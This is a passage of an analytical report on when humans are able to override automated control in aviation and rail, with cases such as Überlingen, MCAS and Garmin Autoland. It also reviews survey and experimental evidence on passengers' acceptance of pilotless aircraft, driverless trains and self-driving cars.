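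Railways face the same problem at GoA2, where the driver supervises an automated train. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a study for Europe's Rail, reviewed earlier research and compared drivers' present work on Sweden's Iron Ore Line with what they would do at GoA2. They expect drivers to have too little to do, become bored and tired, react more slowly and lose skills such as speed control and route knowledge. Drivers trained for GoA2 may also lose those new skills through lack of practice if their railway has few automated trains. The study links boredom and monotony to errors on automated metros, including incidents at Notting Hill Gate in London in 2018 and on the Bucharest metro in 2019. It also reports that Dutch simulations raised the possibility of limiting automatic driving to set periods.

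Dressler and colleagues say that their task analysis still needs checking against real operations, and their simulation in Utrecht does not replace that check. Seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers dealt with delays and disruptions, first with ordinary trains and then with automated ones. The drivers' workload hardly changed. The controllers had more work with automated trains, most clearly in the delay scenario, even though they had handled the same delays that morning and said the repetition made the task easier. The simulator could not reproduce a serious incident, so no driver had to take over in an emergency. A one-day simulation also cannot measure how much skill drivers lose over years.

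*Autonomous rail transport* (2026), a German Aerospace Center (DLR) summary of its own research, recommends scepticism about GoA2 because of how monotony may affect drivers. If this concern is right, a railway might do better to leave drivers with real work or to stop relying on them in emergencies.

### The rule to obey the machine after Überlingen

One aviation rule already requires pilots to obey a machine rather than a person. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they can disregard the instruction.

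On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, one controller in Zurich was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Technical work had disabled a visual warning of conflicts and, for several minutes, the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

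Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, although their co-pilot questioned this twice, and the collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

The collision shows how an override can be more dangerous when machines coordinate with each other. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system's instruction to descend, which depended on the Tupolev climbing, and they died because the Tupolev descended too. But the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow the system over air traffic control. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

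Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless this would be too dangerous. Japan had asked for the same change after a near collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, gave TCAS precedence in November 2003, according to *Überlingen*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets.

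Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS advisories. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) describes a study of nine million flight hours by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Crews followed only 38% of the advisories, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after an advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of them incorrectly. The full report (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) adds that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with TCAS out of service or set to warn of traffic without giving instructions.

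EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives lower figures from a survey of 3,800 pilots. They had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. They had responded to 6% of advisories in the opposite direction, which is still well above the 1% in the example. If pilots overruled the machine in 6% of the emergencies it was handling correctly, and the other values stayed the same, an override would help only if the machine got more than about one emergency in 43 wrong.

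However, a slow or weak response to TCAS is not the same as a decision to overrule it. The chance of disaster is also far below a fifth, since most aircraft that come too close would miss each other anyway. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol considered its radar study "not well placed" to determine directly whether these responses made flying less safe. But the study shows that a rule alone does not make people obey a machine, even when they have only seconds to decide. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow the advisories. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre, although the pilots can still disconnect it.

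### Automatic brakes and the fighter that pulls itself up

Automatic train protection gives the machine more authority than TCAS does. It compares a train's speed with the limit and with the distance to the next stop signal, and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. It makes few decisions, and stopping is usually safe, so braking by mistake normally causes only a delay. A driver who could release the brakes at will might cause a collision. Dressler and colleagues describe a similar safeguard at GoA2. If a train reaches a section where automatic driving is not allowed and the driver fails to take over, the train brakes automatically.

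At Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999, a commuter train without automatic protection passed a red signal and hit an express, killing 31 people. Two years earlier, at nearby Southall, an express passed a red signal and collided with a freight train, killing seven. That express had automatic protection, which can brake a train against the driver's wishes, but the railway was able to run the train with the system switched off.

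In 2014 the US Air Force introduced an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, and a warning is useless then. This happened to a student pilot over Arizona in 2016. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive as he came round. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

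Fighter pilots can override the system, so its designers had to give them little reason to. The designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. In a study of test pilots, Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues found that trust depended on avoiding needless interventions, on an escape manoeuvre similar to the one a pilot would choose, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

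An emergency machine for airliners could not copy all of this. It would have to act while the pilots were awake and busy, choose between several bad options, and perhaps begin at once because the aircraft would lose height while it waited. The pilots would disagree with it more often. The number of lives saved shows that the fighter system is useful, but a full comparison would also need a count of the times it intervened wrongly or failed to intervene.

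### The first emergency use of automatic landing

A human override is no use to pilots who are incapacitated. In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 aircraft have it, and that in February the FAA approved it for a twin-engine jet for the first time.

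Both pilots were conscious when Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air with no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, after an automatic descent Autoland takes over only if nobody responds to its check, so the crew presumably gave it no input. The operator said the pilots chose to leave it on because of the cloud, ice, mountains and unexplained loss of pressure, but watched it and were ready to take over. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

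This crew chose not to overrule the machine in a confusing emergency, when many people would most want a human to take charge. But one safe landing is very weak evidence of how often the system fails, and the two pilots, who were conscious and had oxygen, might have landed safely without it.

The override was also a poor one. The operator described the system as all or nothing, and The Air Current reports that the pilots apparently had to cancel the landing system to speak on any frequency other than the emergency one. The flight manual supplement does not mention that the system cannot break off a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would need to know to decide when to step in.

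Garmin designed its emergency landing system for aircraft whose pilots can do nothing. Without it, such a flight would probably end in a crash, so even a system with a fairly high error rate would save lives. The FAA therefore accepted less reliability than it demands of automatic landing systems on airliners. When capable pilots are on board, the system has to be compared with them, and it was not certified for use in that situation. The aircraft's manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA says partial incapacitation is enough.

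The Air Current reports that many researchers would often rather automate a task entirely than have people share it with a machine. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told the site that automating all the tasks in a function is generally safer because it removes errors in the interaction between people and machines. Engine computers already control fuel flow this way. On Air Inter Flight 148 in 1992, by contrast, the crew probably entered a command while the autopilot was in the wrong mode, and 87 people died. The formula counts errors by the machine and by the human, but not errors in the interaction between them, such as this one.

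### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots needed to overrule a machine and could not do it in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the co-pilot, who could not keep the aircraft up. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

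The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail and flew on to their destination. So a crew could save the aircraft, but Boeing had made that less likely by leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its safety analysis had also assumed that a crew would respond correctly within about four seconds, but in the real cockpit other warnings were sounding at the same time.

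By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not manually turn the wheel that moves the tail. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

On these flights, the machine was much worse than the pilots. The crashes are therefore strong evidence against giving authority to an unreliable machine, but weak evidence against giving it to one that has proved better than a crew. They also show the danger of relying on an override. A manufacturer that expects pilots to catch nearly every failure may accept a higher error rate, and people will die if the pilots catch only half of those failures.

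Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes made errors less likely and easier to correct. If a machine has to choose where to land within seconds, its manufacturer may be able to make errors less likely but not give pilots time to correct them.

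## What passengers say about crewless aircraft and trains

An airline has to sell tickets, whatever it decides about the override. Almost all the evidence on pilotless aircraft is what people say they would do, but there is also a long record of what passengers have done on driverless trains.

### Surveys on pilotless airliners since 2003

*Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (Vance, Bird and Tiffin, 2019) summarises earlier surveys and adds a new one. The earlier surveys include those by the researchers MacSween-George and Tam, by Vance himself and by the Swiss bank UBS. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) describes a survey by Ansys, an engineering software company. Researchers at Kingston University London published the most recent survey as *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025).

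| Survey | Respondents | What they answered | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacSween-George, 2003 | 200 people, a convenience sample | Whether they would fly in an automated aircraft | 11% |
| Tam, 2011 | Aircraft traders and Purdue University staff | Whether they supported a fully automated airliner | 13% |
| Vance, 2013 | 1,506 people, mostly in aviation, science or mathematics | How likely they were to fly on one in the foreseeable future | 31% on average |
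| UBS, 2017 | 7,940 people in five countries | How likely they were to take a pilotless flight | 17% |
| Vance, 2018 | 1,021 American adults on a paid website | The same question as in 2013 | 48% on average |
| Ansys, 2019 | More than 22,000 people in 11 markets | Whether they would board one in the next decade | 58% |
| Kingston, 2025 | 312 passengers, 93% of them aged 18 to 34 | Whether they would board one | 23% |

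The respondents in the surveys up to 2018 differ too much to show whether people were becoming more willing to fly without pilots. Vance and colleagues nevertheless drew a rising curve through the results and concluded that they were. For the 2018 survey, the researchers paid people 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and almost two-thirds of them were 35 or younger. UBS had found that young and highly educated people were more willing to fly without pilots, so the 2018 average probably overstates the public's willingness. The Kingston respondents were younger still, yet only 23% would definitely or probably board, and 61% were unlikely to.

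The result also depends on how researchers measure willingness. Vance's respondents marked their likelihood of flying on a scale from 0 to 100, and the 48% in the table is the average mark. Counting everyone who marked more than 50 as willing gives 53%.

Journalists made the answers to a UBS survey sound firmer than they were. UBS surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia in April and May 2017, and 54% said they were "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to take a pilotless flight. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated*, wrote that 54% "refuse" to board. Fox News added that they would probably refuse even if the fare was cheaper, but this combines the answers to two questions. On the question about price, half of all respondents said no discount would make them buy a ticket. Fox News also reported that 27% of Americans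 were willing to fly, compared with 13% of French and German travellers.

Some of the surveys' sponsors have an interest in the results. Ansys, which hopes to sell software to aircraft designers, reported the greatest willingness, while unions have reported strong opposition. A pilots' commentary in Fortune (2024) cites a survey by the International Transport Workers' Federation in which 76% of people said they would not feel comfortable on an aircraft without a pilot. The difference does not mean that either side falsified anything, because being comfortable is a stricter test than being willing, and many nervous passengers fly today.

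The Air Line Pilots Association surveyed 1,109 Americans in 2018, and 81% opposed removing pilots from the cockpit on safety grounds. According to Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners*, 80% thought two pilots working together would handle an emergency best, while 8% chose a single pilot, 7% an on-board computer and 5% remote flying technology. So most of them thought that removing the pilots would make emergencies more dangerous, and we can infer little from their opposition about what they would want if they believed it would make emergencies safer.

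There seems to be no large poll on pilotless airliners from 2026. EASA planned a public survey that year on artificial intelligence in aviation, including whether people should always be able to step in, but none of its five scenarios involves passengers flying without a pilot. The scenarios are drone landings, air traffic planning, maintenance, taxiing and airport management, according to Money.ro's Romanian-language article *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*

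### What a safety record, a later date or a cheaper ticket changes

The Kingston researchers also asked people how likely they would be to fly on a pilotless aircraft if such aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones. This time 47% said they were likely to and 31% highly likely, a total of 78%. The same 312 people answered both questions, so more than half of them said they were likely to fly given such a record but did not say so without it. Their objection appears to be mainly about safety.

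This is encouraging for an airline whose machine really is better, but it calls for some caution. About two-thirds of the respondents were men, and the online questionnaire had spread partly through social media. The question also made it easy to say yes, because it removed the obvious worry by letting respondents assume that the record was real, which passengers could not do. Even then, 19% were still unlikely to fly. Some of them may have had reasons other than safety, or may have doubted that any record could be good enough.

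People are also more willing to fly in an autonomous aircraft if the flight is further in the future. In the Ansys survey, seven in ten people said they would fly in one during their lifetime, compared with 58% in the next decade. People who picture a flight 30 years from now may imagine an aircraft that others have already tried. According to Nusca, UBS similarly expected that a majority might be willing by the middle of the century.

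Cheaper tickets have had a smaller effect. In a second survey in 2003, MacSween-George gave half of 120 people a paragraph about pilot error and hijacking and the other half nothing. Among those who got nothing, 12% said they would fly on business and 12% said they would fly at half price. Among those who got the paragraph, 10% would fly on business and 17% at half price, a difference of only about four people in a group of 60. In the Kingston survey, 223 of the 312 passengers said a proven safety record would influence them, and 156 said cost would.

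Vance tested price together with other details in 2013. Respondents answered the question about flying before and after reading one of 16 versions of a story about future air travel. Their average likelihood of flying rose from 31% to 43%. A bigger price cut added only about two percentage points to the share willing to fly, while a more trustworthy airline and more capable automation each added about five. Raising the life insurance payout from $6 million to $60 million lowered the share by more than four points. Vance and colleagues suspected that nobody believed the sums, but the offer may also have made people think about dying. When they repeated the experiment in 2018 with four of the details, the average likelihood rose only from 48% to 52%, and none of the four had a consistent effect.

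### One pilot, or a pilot in reserve

People are much more willing to fly in an automated aircraft if it has a backup pilot. In Tam's survey of aircraft traders and university staff, 13% supported a fully automated airliner, while 78% supported one with a backup pilot on board. The respondents were mostly older people who flew often. Vance and colleagues had to read the percentages off Tam's charts, but the difference is so large that small errors would hardly matter. A backup pilot provides both human presence and human control, so the answers do not show which one respondents wanted.

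Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, asked 117 people in Britain whether they would take a short flight with one pilot. Of the 109 whose answers could be analysed, 46% would, 6% might and the rest would not. The survey did not cover long flights, which had worried people more in the discussion groups held beforehand.

Those groups included 18 people, of whom nine would fly, three were unsure and six would not. All four groups brought up the Germanwings crash. People also worried that the pilot might have a heart attack, be drunk or be too tired, with nobody there to notice. An aircraft with no pilot would avoid these problems, but many participants distrusted computers too. One had seen the film *Sully*, about the Hudson landing, and concluded that people need to be able to override things. Some would have been happier if a person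 on the ground could take over, but others asked what would happen if the connection failed.

Stewart and Harris cite earlier research in which passengers were most willing to fly with the usual two pilots, less willing with one pilot supported from the ground, and least willing with no pilot. It therefore seems that an airline would lose some passengers with each pilot it removed. Moving to one pilot first would let it find out how many.

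### Most Europeans would give up the driver before the attendant

Train passengers are more open to automation, especially if staff are on board. Between May and September 2025, Borsci and colleagues described the grades of automation (GoA) to respondents in 23 European countries and asked which they would choose. GoA3, which has an attendant but no driver, was the most popular at 47%. Another 36% chose GoA2 and 10% chose GoA1, both of which keep a driver. Only 7% chose GoA4, which needs no staff on board. In total, 54% chose a train without a driver, and 93% chose one that would always have staff on board.

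The sample was far from representative. About 61% of respondents were men, their average age was 37, and almost half lived in Southern Europe. The researchers paid 381 of the 519 through an online panel and found the others on social media. Nearly three in ten worked in rail or had friends or family who did. Southern Europeans tended to prefer higher grades of automation than people in Western and Northern Europe, and men were less likely than women to prefer a human driver. A balanced sample would probably have chosen somewhat less automation, and the small majority for driverless trains could easily have been a minority.

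When asked what kind of train they would prefer to ride, 35% of respondents wanted a human driver, 12% wanted a driverless train, and 53% said that either was fine. Many people who chose GoA3 therefore had no strong preference for a train without a driver.

It is less clear why respondents wanted an attendant. They rated the importance of various features from 1 to 5. An attendant on board who could drive if needed scored 3.95, and one sitting in the driver's cab scored 3.89. Staff who could give information and help scored almost the same, at 3.88. Information on screens also scored 3.95, but talking to remote staff by phone or app scored 3.45 and talking to robots 2.77. These scores don't show whether people would accept an attendant who could help them but could not drive the train.

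Borsci and colleagues also review other studies with similar findings. In French interviews by Lemonnier and colleagues (2023), people associated unstaffed trains with being abandoned, especially in an emergency or if somebody fell ill. They doubted that a remote supervisor, perhaps watching several trains, would pay attention or understand what was happening. In a survey by Fraszczyk and Mulley (2017), more than 60% of respondents wanted to keep a driver's cab that served no practical purpose.

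The German Aerospace Center surveyed more than 1,500 people about driverless trains (GoA3 or above). Its *Support for and acceptance of GoA3+ in passenger rail transport* gives the results by type of service.

| Type of train | Would not mind an autonomous one | Would prefer an autonomous one |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 53% | 22% |
| Regional | 44% | 19% |
| Long-distance | 36% | 13% |

The wording is easy to agree with. DLR's example of not minding is a person who would accept an autonomous train replacing an ordinary one in their neighbourhood. Somebody could accept that and still never board it. The category "GoA3 or above" also combines trains that have an attendant with trains that don't, a difference that Borsci and colleagues found to matter a great deal.

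### Why trains do better than aircraft

On the rail question closest to the aircraft surveys, about 65% of Borsci and colleagues' respondents did not mind riding without a driver. Only 23% of the Kingston passengers would board a pilotless aircraft. Both groups were fairly young and mostly male, but they answered different questions, and the train might still have had an attendant. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is large enough that a fairer comparison would probably still show one.

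Several things could explain why passengers accept driverless trains more readily than pilotless aircraft. A train can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Trains also don't steer, and most driverless ones run on guarded track, so the machine has fewer decisions to make. People in many cities have seen driverless trains, but nobody has seen a pilotless airliner full of passengers.

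None of these surveys tested whether the ability to stop or the guarded track makes the difference, so both explanations remain sensible guesses. Researchers could test them by asking the same people about a train and an aircraft with the same stated accident rate, or about the same metro with and without barriers at the platform edge.

Passengers' views must depend on more than whether a vehicle runs on rails and can stop. DLR's study covered three kinds of train, all of which do both, yet the share of respondents who would not mind automation fell from 53% for suburban trains to 36% for long-distance ones. Speed could explain the difference, since a fast train takes longer to stop and a collision is worse. Distance from help could also explain it, since a long-distance train may stop many kilometres from a station, and many of DLR's respondents worried about who would assist them if something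 failed. Familiarity may matter too, because driverless metros are more common than driverless intercity trains. All three explanations would also make people more reluctant to board a pilotless aircraft, and the percentages don't show how much each one matters.

Researchers have studied familiarity mostly by comparing people who have used automated transport with people who have not. In a German survey by Cogan and colleagues (2022), people with any experience of autonomous vehicles were three times as likely to strongly support driverless trains, but it is harder to establish whether experience changes people's minds. Lemonnier and colleagues found that people who knew little about autonomous trains kept comparing the trains with automated metros they had used.

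### Lifts without operators

The lift is the usual historical example. Push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves existed by the 1890s, mainly in small residential buildings. Large offices and department stores kept operators for another half-century. In September 1945 a strike by operators and other building workers in New York left many tall buildings barely usable. By 1950 manufacturers could coordinate several lifts automatically, and Otis installed lifts without operators in a Dallas office building. Over the following decades operators disappeared from most buildings.

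Early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, which was no use in a busy tower, so owners had a practical reason to keep operators. Later, better controls and the cost of wages gave them reasons to remove operators, whatever passengers thought. Passengers overcoming their fear, a common explanation for the change, may also have played a part, but there are no good surveys from before and after it to show how many people changed their minds.

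One advantage of lifts as evidence is that their passengers included anxious people as well as enthusiasts, because somebody who worked on the thirtieth floor could hardly refuse to use one. Almost everybody now rides without an operator, and hardly anyone thinks about it. But a lift resembles a train more than an aircraft, because it runs in a closed shaft and, if its power fails, brakes hold it in place while the passengers wait.

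### Driverless metros and two accidents in Japan

Driverless urban trains began carrying passengers in Kobe and Osaka in 1981 and in Lille in 1983. Most later driverless lines also opened that way, so their passengers didn't have to give up a driver they were used to. Line 1 of the Paris Métro is more informative because it ran with drivers from 1900 until the operator automated it in 2011 and 2012. Its passengers had not chosen a driverless line, and it is still one of the busiest in the city.

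Some passengers on Line 1 of the Paris Métro could instead take the RER A, a suburban railway with drivers that serves several of the same stations. Counting how many switched to it when Line 1 lost its drivers would measure acceptance better than an opinion poll. The count could still overstate acceptance, because automated trains can run closer together, and people might put up with a system they dislike in order to wait less.

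London's Docklands Light Railway has run driverless trains with attendants (GoA3) for nearly four decades. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology for buses, trains*, most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Familiarity may explain this, but Europeans who have never been to London also generally prefer GoA3. Comfort with trains does not necessarily extend to the road. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nations, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

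Driverless railways have also had accidents. On 5 October 1993, a train on Osaka's Nanko Port Town Line failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. On 1 June 2019, a train at a terminus in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and also hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver looking out of the window would probably have noticed either error at once.

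Neither the Yokohama nor the Osaka accident ended driverless trains on its own line or elsewhere in Japan. After the Yokohama accident, the operator brought back drivers when service resumed a few days later, but it returned to driverless running about three months after the accident. The Osaka line is also driverless today.

We know what the operators did but much less about what passengers thought, and people who live along such lines may have no convenient alternative, so we can't conclude that passengers forgave the machines. Neither accident killed anyone. A pilotless airliner that crashed with 200 people on board might provoke a very different reaction, even if pilotless airliners still had a better safety record than human crews.

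### Does riding change people's minds?

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, provide recent evidence about people who had a choice. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) describes a February survey of 5,119 American adults. Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 71% said they would be uncomfortable, including 43% not at all comfortable. This was true across age groups, incomes and regions. But among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

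People who were already comfortable may have been the first to try a ride, so their comfort afterward doesn't show that the ride caused it.

| | Very comfortable | Not very comfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Have not ridden | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 very comfortable people, 20 (29%) have taken a ride, compared with 30 of the 932 others (3%). If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people were about nine times as likely to try a driverless car. That is quite believable, because the service operates in a limited number of cities and people have to seek it out. If riders instead started out like everyone else, riding raised the share who were very comfortable from 5% to 40%, which is still less than half. Pew's figures are consistent with both explanations, and the truth is probably somewhere between them.

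The rail studies have the same weakness. Borsci and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Pakusch and Bossauer in which 88% of people with experience of autonomous transport intended to use it in future, but people who dislike automation may have avoided trying it. About 37% of Borsci and colleagues' own respondents had used an autonomous train, tram, car or similar vehicle. Experience is not among the factors that predicted which grade of automation people preferred in their statistical model. It might still have an effect by making people more supportive of autonomous trains in general, which was a separate factor in the model.

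Using ordinary trains has no consistent effect on acceptance either. Fraszczyk and Mulley found users more positive about driverless trains than non-users. In a German survey by Morast and colleagues (2023), however, occasional travellers were more willing than daily ones to accept high grades of automation. In the European survey, people who rarely commuted by train were more likely to prefer a driverless one. Perhaps regular passengers have seen more breakdowns and know what staff do when a train is stuck, or they have more to lose if the change goes badly.

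DLR states that pilot projects such as Nuremberg's driverless urban trains increase acceptance, but gives no figures. Researchers could test this by asking people in a city the same questions before its driverless service opened and a year later, whether or not they had used it. They could also offer free rides to people chosen at random and compare everyone who received an offer, including those who declined, with similar people who received none. Counting only those who accepted would again measure mostly people who were willing to begin with.

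## Do people accept the machine when told it is safer?

People who say in a survey that they would not fly on a pilotless aircraft may doubt that it is safe, or they may want a pilot even if the aircraft is safer without one. Proof of its safety could change the minds of only the first group.

Doubt about safety is common. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) reviews earlier surveys on self-driving vehicles. In one, worry about safety was the biggest obstacle to interest, and in another, almost half of public transport users were reluctant to ride autonomous buses, mainly for the same reason. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* reports that 93% of pilots agreed that automation improves safety, yet 80% opposed removing human pilots entirely. Pilots could consistently hold both views because the automation they know works alongside a crew, so the first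 answer doesn't rule out doubt about the safety of pilotless aircraft.

A better test is to tell everyone the same safety figure for a vehicle and vary only whether a human or a machine controls it. If people still choose the human more often, the stated risk can't explain their preference, though they may not believe the figure. Researchers have run such tests on cars.

### Self-driving cars with a stated safety record

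*How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes three studies of 4,566 people in total. For Study 1, the polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of Americans, 1,745 of whom answered the main questions. Half imagined that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies had calculated how safe each human driver was. Everyone then gave the lowest safety level at which they would accept a ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents).

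Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The researchers took the 10% figure from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which estimated that introducing such cars early would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for nearly perfect ones. However, people were no more willing to ride with a human driver who was 10% safer than average, so the low figure is not evidence of a dislike of machines. Significantly fewer people accepted the car than the human driver only when each would avoid 75% or 90% of accidents. At 50%, fewer people also accepted the car, but the difference could have been due to chance.

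Respondents also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the self-driving car to be safer. Nobody could rate themselves below average on this scale, so in Study 2 the researchers asked 896 Americans to rank their driving safety by percentile. The median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of drivers. At all but the lowest levels, people were again less willing to ride with a machine than with a human of the same rank. Nineteen people would have accepted the worst-ranked machine, while only one would have accepted the worst-ranked human. The researchers suspect that these 19 were enthusiasts.

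The wording of Study 2 was confusing because it mixed two measures of safety. The question explained what "10% safer than the average human" would mean for the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, but respondents then had to mark the share of drivers that the car must outperform. A car that outperforms only 10% of drivers is much worse than the average driver. This probably distorted the levels people chose, but is less likely to have caused the gap between humans and machines, since both groups used the same scale.

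In Study 3, the researchers tried to correct people's opinion of their own driving by telling half of 1,925 participants on Mechanical Turk that most people overrate themselves, with driving as an example. Those who were told this ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd in the other half. They also accepted a lower standard from a human driver, but their standard for a self-driving car did not fall measurably. Across both halves, people wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human to be safer than 68%. The study ran in May 2018, two months after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which may have made people stricter about machines.

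The failed correction casts doubt on whether people demand so much of the car because they overrate themselves. The two answers might be correlated for another reason, such as some people moving every slider far to the right.

### Passengers who never fly the aircraft

Overrating one's own skill could explain why a motorist refuses a self-driving car, but it cannot explain why passengers refuse a pilotless aircraft or a driverless train, since they were never going to operate it themselves. In Study 2, the preference for a human was strongest among people who had not ranked themselves especially high.

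The table uses the regression results that Shariff and colleagues published. It compares the odds of accepting a human driver (the number of people who would ride divided by the number who would not) with the odds of accepting a machine of the same rank. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high for the human, and a value below 1 means they were higher for the machine.

| Driver or machine is safer than | People who ranked themselves no higher than this | People who ranked themselves higher |
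|---|---|---|
| 50% of drivers | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% of drivers | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% of drivers | 5.5 | 1.4 |

At the two upper levels, people who thought they drove better than the driver or machine on offer treated humans and machines much alike. Those who did not think so were often content with a good human driver but wanted more from a machine. Study 1 showed no clear difference between the groups, so the pattern needs to be replicated. Still, the pattern gives no reason to expect the preference for a human to disappear among passengers, who have no driving of their own to compare.

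Passengers may overrate human pilots. Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots* (2019), an opinion article, reports that many consumers think pilots fly by hand much more than pilots actually do. Researchers have paid little attention to how people rate human operators. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that studies of self-driving cars mostly measure how risky people find the machine, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them.

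The same paper cites research in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from drivers' mistakes, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Airline passengers are also at risk from someone else's mistakes, but most never see a pilot make one, whereas cyclists see bad driving every day.

### A paid choice with known odds

Respondents in the car studies may not have believed the safety figures. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues largely avoided this problem by paying participants according to stated odds. In November 2020, participants in a laboratory at a German university played the owner of a business and chose between an algorithm and human experts. One group ran a driving service and chose between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Other groups chose who would read medical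 scans, assess criminal cases, match couples, select recipes or forecast the weather.

In every case the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the human experts had 60%. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them 40 cents on average. They also had to pass a test showing they understood the task. Even participants who doubted real autonomous vehicles had no financial reason to choose the drivers.

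Some people chose the humans anyway, and they did so more often when a failure would be serious, as in driving, medicine and criminal justice. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder when more is at stake.

This is the best evidence that disbelief does not fully explain the preference for humans. However, 40 cents is a small price for expressing a preference, and a business owner's choice puts customers at risk, not the owner. It is unclear how much it matters who bears the risk. Filiz and colleagues cite experiments by Utz, Wolfers and Göritz that compared people who make a decision with people affected by it. The two groups' choices between a human and an algorithm differed in only one of three situations, the distribution of ventilators to Covid-19 patients.

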